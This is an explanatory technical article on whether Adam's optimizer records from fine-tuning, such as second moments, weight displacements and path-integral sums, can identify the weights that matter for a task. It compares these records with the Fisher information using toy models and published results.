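# Locating task-relevant weights in language models from optimizer update statistics

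## What does Adam record during fine-tuning, and what would it mean for a weight to matter?

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It has millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, most of them in matrices. Training changes the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the text in a set of examples. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model does on those examples, usually the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. The gradient has one entry per weight, which is the slope of the loss as that weight changes and all the others stay fixed.

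Fine-tuning takes a model that has already had general training (pretraining) and trains it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose, such as solving maths problems. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which uses less memory, freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small extra matrices for each matrix it adapts. In both cases an optimizer, usually Adam, turns gradients into weight changes. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) describe Adam as the dominant optimizer for both pretraining and fine-tuning large language models in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*.

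Adam stores two numbers for every weight it trains, and developers usually throw them away when the run ends. Some researchers think these numbers, or quantities computed from them, indicate which weights matter for the task. Here, an "update signature" means a pattern over a model's weights, computed from the optimizer records of a fine-tuning run, that supposedly marks a task.

### The update rules

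Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gave the algorithm. At each step t the optimizer receives the gradient g for a small random batch of examples and does the following for each weight θ separately:

```
mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ
vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²
m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ)
v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)
θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)
```

For each weight, Adam keeps two running averages that start at zero. The first moment, m, averages the weight's gradient, and the second moment, v, averages its squared gradient. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how fast old gradients fade from m and v, and Kingma and Ba suggest 0.9 and 0.999. At those settings, a gradient's share in m drops to about a third after ten steps, while its share in v takes about a thousand steps to drop that far. At the end of a run, m therefore reflects the last few dozen batches at most, while v reflects a few thousand, which can be all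 the batches in a short fine-tuning run. Gradients of opposite sign cancel in m but not in v, so a weight whose gradient flips between +1 and −1 ends up with m near zero and v near 1.

m̂ and v̂ correct for the fact that both averages start at zero, which makes them too small early on. After one step, v is only a thousandth of the squared gradient. Kingma and Ba show that the expected value of v at step t is the true mean square times (1 − β₂ᵗ), as long as the gradients keep the same distribution, so dividing by that factor removes the bias. The learning rate α scales the step. Kingma and Ba suggest 0.001, though runs on large language models often use values nearer 0.00001. The constant ε, by default 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. A weight that gets the same gradient at every step moves by almost exactly α each time, because m̂ and √v̂ are then the same size.

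Most fine-tuning runs use a variant, AdamW, which differs in its handling of weight decay, a steady pull of every weight towards zero. Common software libraries used to add this pull to the gradient. It then entered m and v, and Adam divided it by √v̂ along with everything else, which weakened the decay for exactly those weights that had large gradients. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, took the pull out of the gradient and applied it directly:

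```
θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − ηₜ ( α m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) + λ θₜ₋₁ )
```

Here λ is the strength of the decay and ηₜ is a multiplier that raises or lowers both terms over the run. The widely used PyTorch library uses a slightly different form. In *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, each step first multiplies the weight by (1 − learning rate × λ), with λ = 0.01 by default, and then applies the Adam update.

AdamW's m and v don't directly record weight decay, though it does affect the weight's final value. Even a weight whose gradient was zero throughout fine-tuning shrinks. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and PyTorch's default decay, it loses about 0.01% of its value over 1,000 steps. A weight of size 1 would therefore shrink by only 0.0001, while a weight with a constant gradient would move by 0.01 over the same steps.

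Other optimizers store different statistics, or fewer. Muon, which Qu and colleagues compare with Adam, keeps a running average of the gradient for each weight matrix and reshapes it so that the step has nearly equal size in all directions of the matrix. It keeps no second moment, so the matrices it trains have no v to read. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) contrasts AdamW, which stores two full moment vectors, with more memory-efficient designs such as Adafactor, which stores only row and column summaries of the squared gradients.

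### What a run leaves behind

Researchers can get at least six statistics from an Adam run, and these differ a good deal in the saved data they require. In the table, a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights.

| Statistic, for one weight | How to compute it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Net displacement | Value after fine-tuning minus value before | Two checkpoints |
| Path length | Sum of the absolute sizes of all its steps | The whole run |
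| Average signed step | Mean of m / (√v + ε) over all steps | The whole run |
| Final m | Read it from the optimizer | Final optimizer state |
| Final v | Read it from the optimizer | Final optimizer state |
| v × squared displacement | Final v times the square of net displacement | Final optimizer state and two checkpoints |

Path length can be much larger than net displacement. For example, a weight that takes 100 steps of 0.001, alternating up and down, has a path length of 0.1 and a net displacement of zero.

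The average signed step is closely related to net displacement. It comes from *EDIT* (Hsieh, Wang and Kung, 2025), which fine-tuned LLaDA-8B, a language model that writes by filling in masked text over several passes, with AdamW and LoRA on reasoning examples. *EDIT* averages the Adam step over the run, leaving out the learning rate and the decay. If the learning rate is constant and there is no decay, this average is the net displacement divided by a constant, with the sign flipped and a small difference from bias correction, because Adam's steps times the learning rate add up to the displacement. Otherwise, the two differ only when the learning rate changes during the run, as it usually does, or when decay contributes. *EDIT* uses the LoRA matrix that starts at zero by default, so the displacement is the finished matrix. The paper's speed and accuracy results leave open how much the whole-run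 record adds to that matrix.

The last row of the table comes from *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025), by Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues. They fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with AdamW on five kinds of task and saved the optimizer state. By a standard approximation, undoing a weight's change Δw near a minimum of the loss raises the loss by about ½HΔw², where H is the curvature, meaning how sharply the loss bends along that weight. Calculating H for a large model takes too much computation, so they use v instead and rank weights by v × Δw².

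Saving v takes about as much space as saving the model. Mahdavinia and colleagues therefore also tried keeping only row and column sums, which for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means 8,192 numbers instead of almost 17 million. More often, the obstacle is that only the developer has the records. Hsieh and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, since released models often come without this kind of training data. Anyone who can download the model from before and after fine-tuning can compute net displacement, so it is the simple baseline that the other statistics need to outperform.

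### Four ways for a weight to matter

We need to define what it means for a weight to matter before we can ask whether any of these numbers can be used to find the weights that do. Three operations on a finished model help with this definition. Each uses a mask, which marks every weight as selected or not. The mask's density is the share of weights it selects.

Grafting copies the fine-tuned values of the selected weights into the original model and leaves the rest as they were. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, write it as

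```
θ_grafted = γ ⊙ θ_finetuned + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pretrained
```

where γ is 1 for selected weights and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Reversion goes the other way: it returns the selected weights of the fine-tuned model to their original values. Reverting a set of weights gives the same model as grafting all the others, which is why Mahdavinia and colleagues can use the word "grafting" for resetting the weights that their mask leaves out. Ablation sets the selected weights, or selected activations (the intermediate values a model computes for a given input), to zero or to some other neutral value.

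Reverting a weight undoes only the change from fine-tuning, while ablating it also removes the value learned in pretraining. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.500 to 0.501, reversion takes back 0.001 and ablation removes the whole 0.501. Under the ½HΔw² approximation, the estimated damage from ablation is about 250,000 times larger, and it is a poor measure of what fine-tuning added. Panigrahi and colleagues saw a related effect in RoBERTa-base, a small language model that they fine-tuned mostly with plain gradient descent. They recovered over 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy by grafting 0.01% of the weights, using a mask found by direct search. When they set the unselected weights to zero instead of their pretrained values, even masks that kept 90% of the weights failed.

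With these operations, "this weight matters for the task" splits into at least four claims.

Weights are **necessary** for an ability if the model loses it when they are reverted or removed. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) tests this on an instruction-tuned Llama model that revises text in response to feedback. The experiment restored base-model weights in bands of eight consecutive blocks, which are the model's repeated layers. It also included a sham copy and a control that restored the same number of weights in eight scattered blocks. The result supported the necessity of the selected band under that intervention, but left open whether consecutive blocks were special. Many fine-tuning changes are not necessary in this sense. In LLaMA-3-8B models fine-tuned on 1,920 examples, *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) reports that returning 20% of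 the weights to their old values improved performance in every case, once by 9.85%.

The selected weights are **sufficient** if grafting them into the original model restores the ability. They still rely on what the rest of that model learned in pretraining, so they are sufficient only in combination with it.

A weight can matter in the sense of **sensitivity**, meaning that a small change in the weight changes the loss. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) treats importance as how the model's behaviour responds when the weight is disturbed. The Fisher diagonal also measures sensitivity, using the average squared gradient of the model's log-likelihood for each weight. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) sets out its variants. Gradient-based measures describe small changes around the weight's present value, but reverting a weight may not be a small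 change.

**Trainability.** A set of weights is trainable if training only those weights, starting from the original model, is enough to learn the task. Panigrahi and colleagues found that weights can be trainable without being sufficient. On QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question, full fine-tuning reached 88.0% accuracy, and training only the model's bias terms (constants that each layer adds) reached 87.8%. But grafting only the biases from a fully fine-tuned model gave poor results. The biases could have learned the task, but ordinary fine-tuning relied mostly on changes to other weights. Weights can also be necessary without being trainable. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that zeroing certain individual weights in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B critically damages the models, but training aimed at those weights fails.

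### Two weights that do the same job

A model with two weights, a and b, is enough to show the disagreement. Its output is min(1, a + b), its target is 1, and its loss is the squared error. Before fine-tuning, a = b = 0, so the output is 0 and the gradient is −2 for each weight. Fine-tuning consists of one Adam step with a learning rate of 1. After bias correction, m̂ = −2 and v̂ = 4 for each weight, so the step is 2/√4 = 1 and both weights become 1. The output is then 1 and the loss is zero.

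Reverting a to 0 leaves the output at 1 because b alone is enough to produce it. The same holds for b, so neither weight is necessary, though the pair is. Grafting a alone into the original model gives an output of 1, so a is sufficient, and so is b. Training a alone from the start teaches the model the task in one step. The final gradient, which measures sensitivity, is exactly zero for both weights because a + b is well past the point where the output stops rising. Every statistic in the table still gives both weights a nonzero score. Their v is 0.004 because of an earlier, nonzero gradient.

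If the output is instead min(a, b), the smaller of the two, and fine-tuning again moves both weights from 0 to 1, then each weight is necessary and neither is sufficient or trainable alone. Their displacements are the same as before, so telling the two models apart requires an intervention.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use OR and AND gates to make the same point about activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another input. Tests of necessity miss both inputs of an OR gate, and tests of sufficiency miss both inputs of an AND gate. It is less clear how often real models behave like the first toy. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes two neurons with the same saturating effect, but cautions that nobody had yet shown such full redundancy in a large language model, where overlapping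 contributions more often add up. Partial redundancy does occur: Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that when researchers disable one component, backups make up for about 70% of its effect, so the component's measured effect is still visible but too small. These cases concern components and activations, and individual weights may behave differently.

### The claim under examination

Hsieh and colleagues state the idea behind update signatures: "Parameters with large, stable updates become critical components of the learned reasoning pathways." In this sentence they don't specify which sense of "critical" they mean, and without that no experiment could contradict the claim.

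We can test the claim by fine-tuning a model on one task with Adam or AdamW and selecting the weights with the highest scores, using a statistic and a density fixed in advance. Grafting those weights should recover more of the new ability than grafting a matched random control, which is a random mask with the same number of weights in each matrix. Reverting them should destroy more of the ability than reverting the control does. The grafting prediction concerns sufficiency and the reversion prediction necessity, and the two-weight model shows that either can fail while the other holds. To be specific to the task, the mask must also do better than a mask of the same density from a run on a different task. For the optimizer's records to be worth saving, it must also beat a mask made by subtracting one checkpoint from the other, which doesn't require those records.

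## Does a large Adam step mean that a weight is important?

Hsieh and colleagues expect the weights with "large, stable updates" to become critical. Under Adam, these two properties are almost the same, because a weight takes large steps mainly when its gradient keeps the same sign from batch to batch. The size of the gradient has little effect on the step.

### Why gradient size drops out

Plain gradient descent moves each weight by the learning rate times its gradient, so a weight with a gradient 1,000 times larger moves 1,000 times further. Adam instead multiplies the learning rate by m̂/√v̂. If all of a weight's gradients were c times larger, m̂ and √v̂ would both be c times larger, and the step would stay the same. Kingma and Ba count this among Adam's advantages. They loosely call m̂/√v̂ a signal-to-noise ratio and show that the step rarely exceeds the learning rate by much.

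*Dissecting Adam* (2017) splits the step into a direction, which comes from the gradient's sign, and a size, which depends on how much the gradient varies relative to its average. If β₁ and β₂ are equal, the split is exact. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) writes it as

```
m / √v = sign(m) / √(1 + σ²/m²)
```

where σ² is a running estimate of the gradient's variance. A weight with no noise takes a full step, the size of the learning rate. If the noise σ is as large as m, the step is 71% of that, and if the noise is ten times as large, the step is 10%. With the default β₂ of 0.999, v covers a much longer stretch of training than m, and the formula holds only roughly.

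Weights that rarely get a gradient are an exception. Suppose a weight belongs to the entry for a rare word and gets a nonzero gradient in only one batch, late in a long run. At the default settings, m becomes 0.1 times that gradient and √v about 0.03 times it, so the weight moves by 3.2 times the learning rate in that step. It keeps moving as m fades, for a total of about 32 times the learning rate, however small the gradient was.

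### Three weights with different gradients

Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 1 and 0.001 over a run of 1,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.00001, ε = 10⁻⁸, the default β₁ and β₂, and no weight decay. Both weights move by the full learning rate at every step, or 0.01 in total.

To first order, the loss falls by the gradient times the distance moved. The drop is 0.01 for the first weight and 0.00001 for the second, a thousandfold difference even though both weights moved the same distance.

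Successive batches pull the third weight in opposite directions, so its gradient alternates between +1 and −1 and averages zero over the data. Its m soon settles into alternating between about +0.05 and −0.05, while √v̂ stays at 1, so the weight takes small steps back and forth. It finishes 0.000018 from its starting point, mostly because of the first ten steps, before m has settled. To first order, these movements don't reduce the loss on the whole dataset.

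| Gradient | Net displacement | Path length | v (bias-corrected) | v × squared displacement | First-order fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Steady, 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00001 |
| Alternating, +1 and −1 | 0.000018 | 0.00054 | 1 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 |

Displacement gives the first two weights the same score, although one contributed 1,000 times as much as the other. The third weight ties with the first when scored by v, and the second comes last. Mahdavinia and colleagues choose weights for grafting by the product of v and squared displacement. This score is clearly highest for the first weight, but it ranks the useless third weight above the second.

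### How close Adam comes to using only the sign

The optimizer Signum keeps m, discards v, and moves every weight by exactly the learning rate at every step, against the sign of m. At a constant learning rate, all weights would have the same path length under Signum, and a weight's net displacement would depend only on how many more steps it took in one direction than in the other. The closer Adam is to Signum, the more its displacements reflect how consistently the sign of m agreed across steps.

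Signum comes quite close to Adam in language-model pretraining. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* compares them by perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. Adam reached 21.86, Signum 23.23 and plain stochastic gradient descent 53.62. Signum therefore closed 96% of the gap between gradient descent and Adam, though it trained about 25% more slowly.

Other experiments let step sizes vary between weights but changed which weight got which size. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) shuffled Adam's size factors randomly among the weights, and training went about as well as before. Kalra, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025), in *When Can You Get Away with Low Memory Adam?*, replaced individual values of v with averages over rows or columns of each matrix. In pretraining a GPT-style model of about 124 million weights, they could do this for 98% of the values and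 still match Adam's performance. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Ratio in Adam*, set β₁ equal to β₂ and rounded each weight's noise-to-signal ratio to one of 16 levels. Performance stayed close to ordinary Adam's in pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, on models of up to a billion weights.

These results show that Adam mostly doesn't need a precise value of v for each weight. This undercuts one argument for reading importance from v, that Adam needs precise values because they reflect each weight's role. But v could still carry information about the task that doesn't help the optimizer, and fine-tuning may differ from pretraining here. When Kalra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, v varied more within each matrix than in pretraining, so averages described it less well. The variation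 was especially large in the query and key matrices, which control how the model relates one token to another. More variation leaves more room for a pattern related to the task, but a pattern could just as easily come from the base model or the data.

### How far noise alone can move a weight

Zhou and colleagues also measured the distribution of the noise-to-signal ratio over the weights during pretraining of Pythia-160M, supervised fine-tuning of Pythia-1B, and reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Both β constants were between 0.90 and 0.95. In every case the distribution was close to what they would expect if each gradient were random noise around zero.

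If the gradients are pure noise and both of Adam's decay constants are 0.9, their formula gives an average step of about 18% of the learning rate. By chance, about one weight in twenty moves by more than 40% of the learning rate. A large value of m/√v at the end of a run is therefore weak evidence that the gradients have consistently pushed the weight in one direction.

Net displacement is better evidence because much of the noise cancels over a run. If the noise is independent from batch to batch, the distance it typically moves a weight grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the distance a consistent pull moves it grows in proportion to the number of steps. In the 1,000-step run above, noise alone would typically move a weight by about 32 learning rates, or 0.0003. A weight whose average gradient is 5% of its noise would drift by a further 0.0005. Zhou and colleagues'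 distribution can't rule out pulls of this size, because they would hardly change its shape.

In a large matrix, many weights can still move far by chance. With normally distributed noise and no consistent pull on any weight, about 26,000 of the nearly 17 million weights in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would move more than 0.001. A mask that selects the top 0.1% by displacement would then contain only weights that moved far by chance. Real fine-tuning does pull some weights consistently, and they may well dominate the top of the ranking, but the ranking alone doesn't show what share of it they make up.

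### What epsilon, weight decay and momentum add

**Epsilon** matters only for very small gradients. A steady gradient of 10⁻⁸, equal to ε, produces half the normal step, and one of 10⁻⁹ produces 9% of it. Below that level, the step is roughly proportional to the gradient, as in plain gradient descent. Most weights in a large model probably have gradients well above ε. If the gradient of a model with 8 billion weights has a norm of 1, a typical entry is about 10⁻⁵, which is 1,000 times ε.

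**Weight decay** moves large weights further than small ones, whatever the task. With AdamW and λ = 0.1, a weight of size 1 shrinks by 0.001 over the run in the example, three times the typical drift from noise. A displacement mask from such a run is biased towards weights that were already large. Anyone who knows λ and the learning rates can estimate the shrinkage and subtract it.

The older form of decay, applied through the gradient, can make Adam take large steps on a weight that gets no gradient from the task. If such a weight is 0.05 and λ = 0.01, decay gives it a gradient of 0.0005, which Adam then divides by roughly 0.0005. The weight moves nearly 0.01 towards zero in 1,000 steps, almost as far as the two steady weights in the table.

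**Momentum**, the averaging in m, shrinks the steps of weights whose gradient keeps changing sign. Without it, the third weight in the example would take full steps back and forth, and its path length would be 0.01, the same as the first weight's. Path length therefore depends on β₁ as well as on the data. Momentum also keeps weights moving in response to old gradients. If a steady gradient stops, the weight moves about nine learning rates further, which is small next to a displacement of 1,000 learning rates but can be most of the movement in the last few steps.

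The delay can cause a layer's movements to increase the loss. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, trained a ResNet, a type of image classifier, by gradient descent with momentum of 0.9, which they describe as a lag of nine steps. The last layer's movements increased the training loss overall. When they reduced the lag for that layer alone, its movements began to decrease the loss, but those of neighbouring layers eventually began to increase it.

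### The sum that would measure a contribution

For a small step, the change in the loss is approximately the sum, over all weights, of each weight's gradient times its movement. Adding this up over the run gives each weight k a share of the total fall in the loss:

```
ωₖ = − Σₜ gₖ(t) · [θₖ(t+1) − θₖ(t)]
```

The minus sign makes ω positive for a weight whose updates reduced the loss. If the steps are small enough and g is the gradient over the whole dataset, the ω values of all the weights add up to the actual fall in the loss. The last column of the table gives ω for the three-weight example: 0.01, 0.00001 and 0.

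Displacement doesn't include the gradient's size, and saved records can supply it only when the gradient is perfectly steady. In that case, √v equals the gradient's size, so multiplying displacement by √v gives the correct values for the first two weights, 0.01 and 0.00001. The third weight gets 0.000018, more than the second, because its √v measures noise. Computing ω properly requires the gradient at every step of the run.

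Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, made early use of this sum. They wanted to train a network on several tasks in sequence without losing the earlier ones. Their method, synaptic intelligence, accumulates ω during each task, and then penalizes changes to weight k during later tasks in proportion to

```
Ωₖ = ωₖ / (Δₖ² + ξ)
```

where Δ is the weight's net displacement on the task and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by Δ² turns a contribution into a sensitivity. By the ½HΔ² approximation, ω/Δ² is about half the curvature H. A weight that reduced the loss a lot over a short distance sits where the loss bends sharply, and moving it again would do damage.

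They tested the method with Adam on small image classifiers. One test had five tasks in sequence, each of which was to tell two handwritten digits apart. By the end, ordinary training had reduced accuracy on the first two tasks to chance, while the protected network lost little. The scores were only partly specific to a task. In a related test that scrambled the pixels differently for each task, the values of ω in the second hidden layer were correlated across tasks under ordinary training, so some of the same weights got credit for different tasks.

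*Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2020) found that these results, which seem to support ω as a measure of importance, had another cause. Synaptic intelligence takes g from the same small batch that produced the step. If noise pushes the gradient up, it also pushes the weight down, and the product counts as progress even if the loss on the whole dataset hasn't changed. For example, the third weight's true contribution is zero, but its same-batch sum is 0.00054, 54 times the second weight's share. Zenke and colleagues had warned that noisy gradients would usually lead to overestimates.

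Benzing separated the two parts by calculating ω with a second, independent batch for the gradient, which removes the bias. On handwritten digits with scrambled pixels, the bias was five to six times larger than the rest of the sum. Benzing also showed that under Adam the biased sum should be roughly proportional to √v, and their correlation was almost 1 on the digit tasks.

The unbiased version was worse at preventing forgetting. Average accuracy on the digits was 97.2% with the original method, 97.2% with the bias alone and 96.3% with the unbiased sum. On a sequence of CIFAR image-recognition tasks, it was 74.4%, 75.1% and 72.5%, respectively. So a score can work well for protecting old skills without measuring how much each weight contributed to learning them. Multiplying gradient by step in an ordinary Adam run may give little more than √v.

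### Curvature and interactions between weights

Even with gradients from the whole dataset, the sum can be far off because the gradient changes during a step. For example, if a weight jumps from one side of a valley in the loss to the same height on the other, the loss doesn't change. But at the start of the step, the loss was sloping downward in the direction of movement, so multiplying the gradient by the step gives a decrease. These errors add up each time the weight jumps across.

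Lan and colleagues measured the error on small image classifiers, using gradients over the full training set. In their Adam runs, the first-order sum overstated the fall in the loss by between 75% and 973%. They reduced the error to below 0.1% by also evaluating the gradient at the middle and end of each step, and at more points where needed. With this corrected measure, on an average Adam step, only 50% to 56% of the weights that had any effect helped. Most weights alternated between helping and hurting, which is consistent with the steps being largely noise.

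Interactions between weights are a deeper problem, because computing the sum more accurately doesn't remove them. Suppose the loss is 1 − ab and both weights go from 0 to 1, so the loss falls from 1 to 0. If a moves first, the loss stays at 1 until b moves, and b gets all the credit. If b moves first, a gets all the credit. If they move together, each gets half. The finished model is the same in all three cases, and reverting either weight raises the loss by 1. The shares of ω add up to 1, the total fall in the loss, while the effects of reverting each weight add up to 2. So even an exact path sum can't replace a reversion test.

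Something similar happens between layers in real networks. Lan and colleagues froze the first layer of the ResNet at its random starting values because its movements had been increasing the loss. The network trained no better, since the other layers then reduced the loss less. The loss change credited to a layer therefore depends partly on what the other layers were doing at the time.

A skill may also be spread over a direction that combines many weights. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) replaced the single weights in the path sum with directions in which the loss curves sharply, and added a correction for curvature. They trained a language model of 9 million weights to add three-digit numbers, and grouped its output digits by how the credit along each direction developed. Digits that require a carry made up as much as 97% of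 a group, compared with at most 79% when they used single weights and 51% when they used the loss alone. They first had to discard directions along which the loss didn't fall overall, because these probably reflected oscillation. The method also needs many checkpoints and computationally expensive curvature calculations, and the largest model they tested had 40 million weights and was trained on Wikipedia.

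## Can Adam's second moment stand in for the Fisher information?

Mahdavinia and colleagues rank weights by v × Δw² because they treat v, Adam's second moment, as an easily computed substitute for curvature. The idea goes back to Kingma and Ba, who described v as an approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, a standard measure of how sensitive a model's predictions are to its weights. If that is right, a saved optimizer state already contains a sensitivity score for every weight.

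### The Fisher diagonal and two of its uses

Suppose a model gives output y the probability p(y|x) on input x. The Fisher diagonal has one entry per weight:

```
Fᵢ = average over inputs x of  E [ (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θᵢ)² ],  with y drawn from p(y|x)
```

The outputs y come from the model's own predictions. F measures how sensitive those predictions are to changes in the weights. *FAdam* (Hwang, 2024) gives the standard result that if each weight changes by a small amount δᵢ, the predictions shift by about ½ Σ Fᵢδᵢ², ignoring interactions between weights. This shift is the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The **empirical Fisher** uses the same formula with the correct outputs from the dataset instead of the model's own.

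Like synaptic intelligence, elastic weight consolidation protects earlier tasks by penalizing changes to important weights, but it measures importance by the Fisher diagonal. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, add a penalty to the new task's loss:

```
(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²
```

where θ* holds the weights after the old task and λ sets the strength. They chose F because it matches the curvature of the loss near a minimum and requires only first derivatives. On handwritten digits with scrambled pixels, a penalty that treated all weights equally kept the network from learning the second task properly, while the Fisher-weighted penalty let it learn the new task without forgetting the old one. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, replicated the benefit, at a slight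 cost to learning new tasks.

*Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks* (Sung, Nair and Raffel, 2021) introduces FISH Mask, which computes the Fisher diagonal before training, selects the weights with the highest values and freezes the rest. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, FISH Mask matched full fine-tuning while training only 0.5% of the 330 million weights in BERT-Large. This is evidence only that the selected weights can be trained to do these tasks.

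### How v differs from the Fisher diagonal

A model with a single weight θ shows most of the differences. It gives token A the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and token B the rest. The derivative of the log-probability is 1 − p when A comes next and −p when B does. At p = 0.9, the Fisher information is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, which is also the curvature of the loss. The last row of the table gives the expected square of a batch's average gradient, which is what v tracks.

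| At p = 0.9 | A comes next every time | A comes next 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the loss | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Fisher | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Empirical Fisher | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Squared average gradient, batch of 128 | 0.01 | 0.0007 |

The Fisher and the empirical Fisher differ because the empirical Fisher uses the true labels. If A comes next every time, the data produce only the small gradient of 0.1, and never the large one that would occur a tenth of the time under the model's predictions. The two measures agree when A comes next as often as the model predicts.

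The last row differs again because Adam receives only the average gradient of a batch, and so it squares after averaging. For a batch of B independent examples, the expected result is

```
μ² + σ²/B
```

where μ is the weight's mean gradient over the data and σ² is its variance. If μ is zero for every weight, v is just the empirical Fisher divided by B, and the ranking stays the same. But averaging doesn't shrink a consistent gradient, so the first dataset now gets a score 14 times higher than the second, when its empirical Fisher was nine times lower. Zhou and colleagues' finding that noise dominates the gradients of most weights suggests that such reversals are uncommon. The exceptions would be weights with unusually consistent gradients, and those are the weights an update signature is supposed to find.

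van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, tested the effect of labels and batches on elastic weight consolidation. The test trained a small ResNet with Adam on five image tasks in sequence, 30 times for each version of the Fisher. Average accuracy was 84.9% with the exact Fisher, 83.8% with one sampled label per image, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher and 83.4% with squared batch averages. Without any protection it was 69.5%. The exact Fisher's lead over the empirical one is only about 1.6 standard errors if the runs were independent, so labels and batches made little difference here compared with having a penalty at all.

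Adam also computes v while the weights are changing, whereas the Fisher describes the model at one setting of the weights. At the default β₂, v averages squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000 steps. (*Fishers for Free?* mistakenly gives about 10,000.) In a run of 230 steps, the first gradient still counts about 80% as much as the last, so v is close to a plain average over the whole run, including steps from before the model had learned the task.

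Finally, v is on a different scale from the Fisher because the optimizer averages the loss over the batch before squaring the gradient. This doesn't affect how weights rank within a model, but it changes the strength of a penalty based on v. In van de Ven's tests, the penalty required a λ orders of magnitude larger with squared batch averages than with the exact Fisher.

### Replacing the Fisher with v in six settings

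In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues replaced the Fisher diagonal with v from Adam or AdamW in six of its published uses. They use "Fisher" to mean the empirical Fisher, so they didn't test the effect of using true labels. Scores in the table are percentages, mostly accuracy, except in the fifth row, which gives the mean reciprocal rank. This is 1 if a method always puts the best dataset first.

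| Use | Model and data | Fisher | v | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging by weighted averaging | Eight T5-Large models fine-tuned on text tasks | 53.6 | 58.0 | 48.5 (plain average) |
| Merging by gradient matching | RoBERTa models for text classification | 93.99 | 94.00 | 93.88 (plain average) |
| Pruning 75% of weights | VGG-13 image classifier, CIFAR-100 | 64.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 (random pruning) |
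| FISH Mask | BERT-Large, GLUE | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 (random mask) |
| Choosing a dataset to train on first | BERT, classification and regression tasks | 0.421 | 0.468 | 0.136 (largest dataset) |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Five-layer image classifier, split CIFAR-100 | 75.96 | 75.30 | 61.82 (no penalty) |

In four of the six settings, Adam's second moment, v, scored within one point of the Fisher information. It did better than the Fisher in the other two, but neither result is reliable. In the dataset-choice test, v led in reciprocal rank, but when the candidates included datasets of every type, it scored 0.261 and the Fisher scored 0.312.

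The merging result depends on when training stops. The table uses models trained for a fixed number of epochs (passes through the data). When Li and colleagues used each model's most accurate checkpoint instead, the Fisher's score rose to 59.0 and v's fell to 55.1. They suggest that v had not yet accumulated over enough steps. In pruning, however, less training didn't hurt v. After 10 epochs instead of 15, v scored 64.3 and the Fisher 64.0, a difference well within the variation between runs.

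They also varied v itself in the split CIFAR-100 test, where a network learns ten image-recognition tasks in sequence:

- With the Fisher's value of λ and no rescaling, v scored 61.53, no better than having no penalty. The scores in the table come from multiplying v by the number of examples in the dataset, a rule of thumb that they don't derive.
- With β₂ = 0.95, which shortens v's memory to about 20 steps, accuracy was 72.80. Old gradients therefore seem to do less harm than averaging over too few batches.
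- Squaring the summed gradient at the end of training, with no running average, gave 75.38. This again suggests that the order of squaring and averaging makes little difference to performance.

These results are for the easiest version of the problem, in which the network is given the task each image belongs to. In a harder version on scrambled digits, where the network had to choose among the classes of all tasks, v scored 29.64, well below both the Fisher (48.25) and training with no penalty (46.73).

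The time saved depends on the use. Computing the Fisher took about 14 hours for the dataset-choice test and 8 hours for the T5 merge, but only 2.5 seconds for pruning. Loading v took less than a second.

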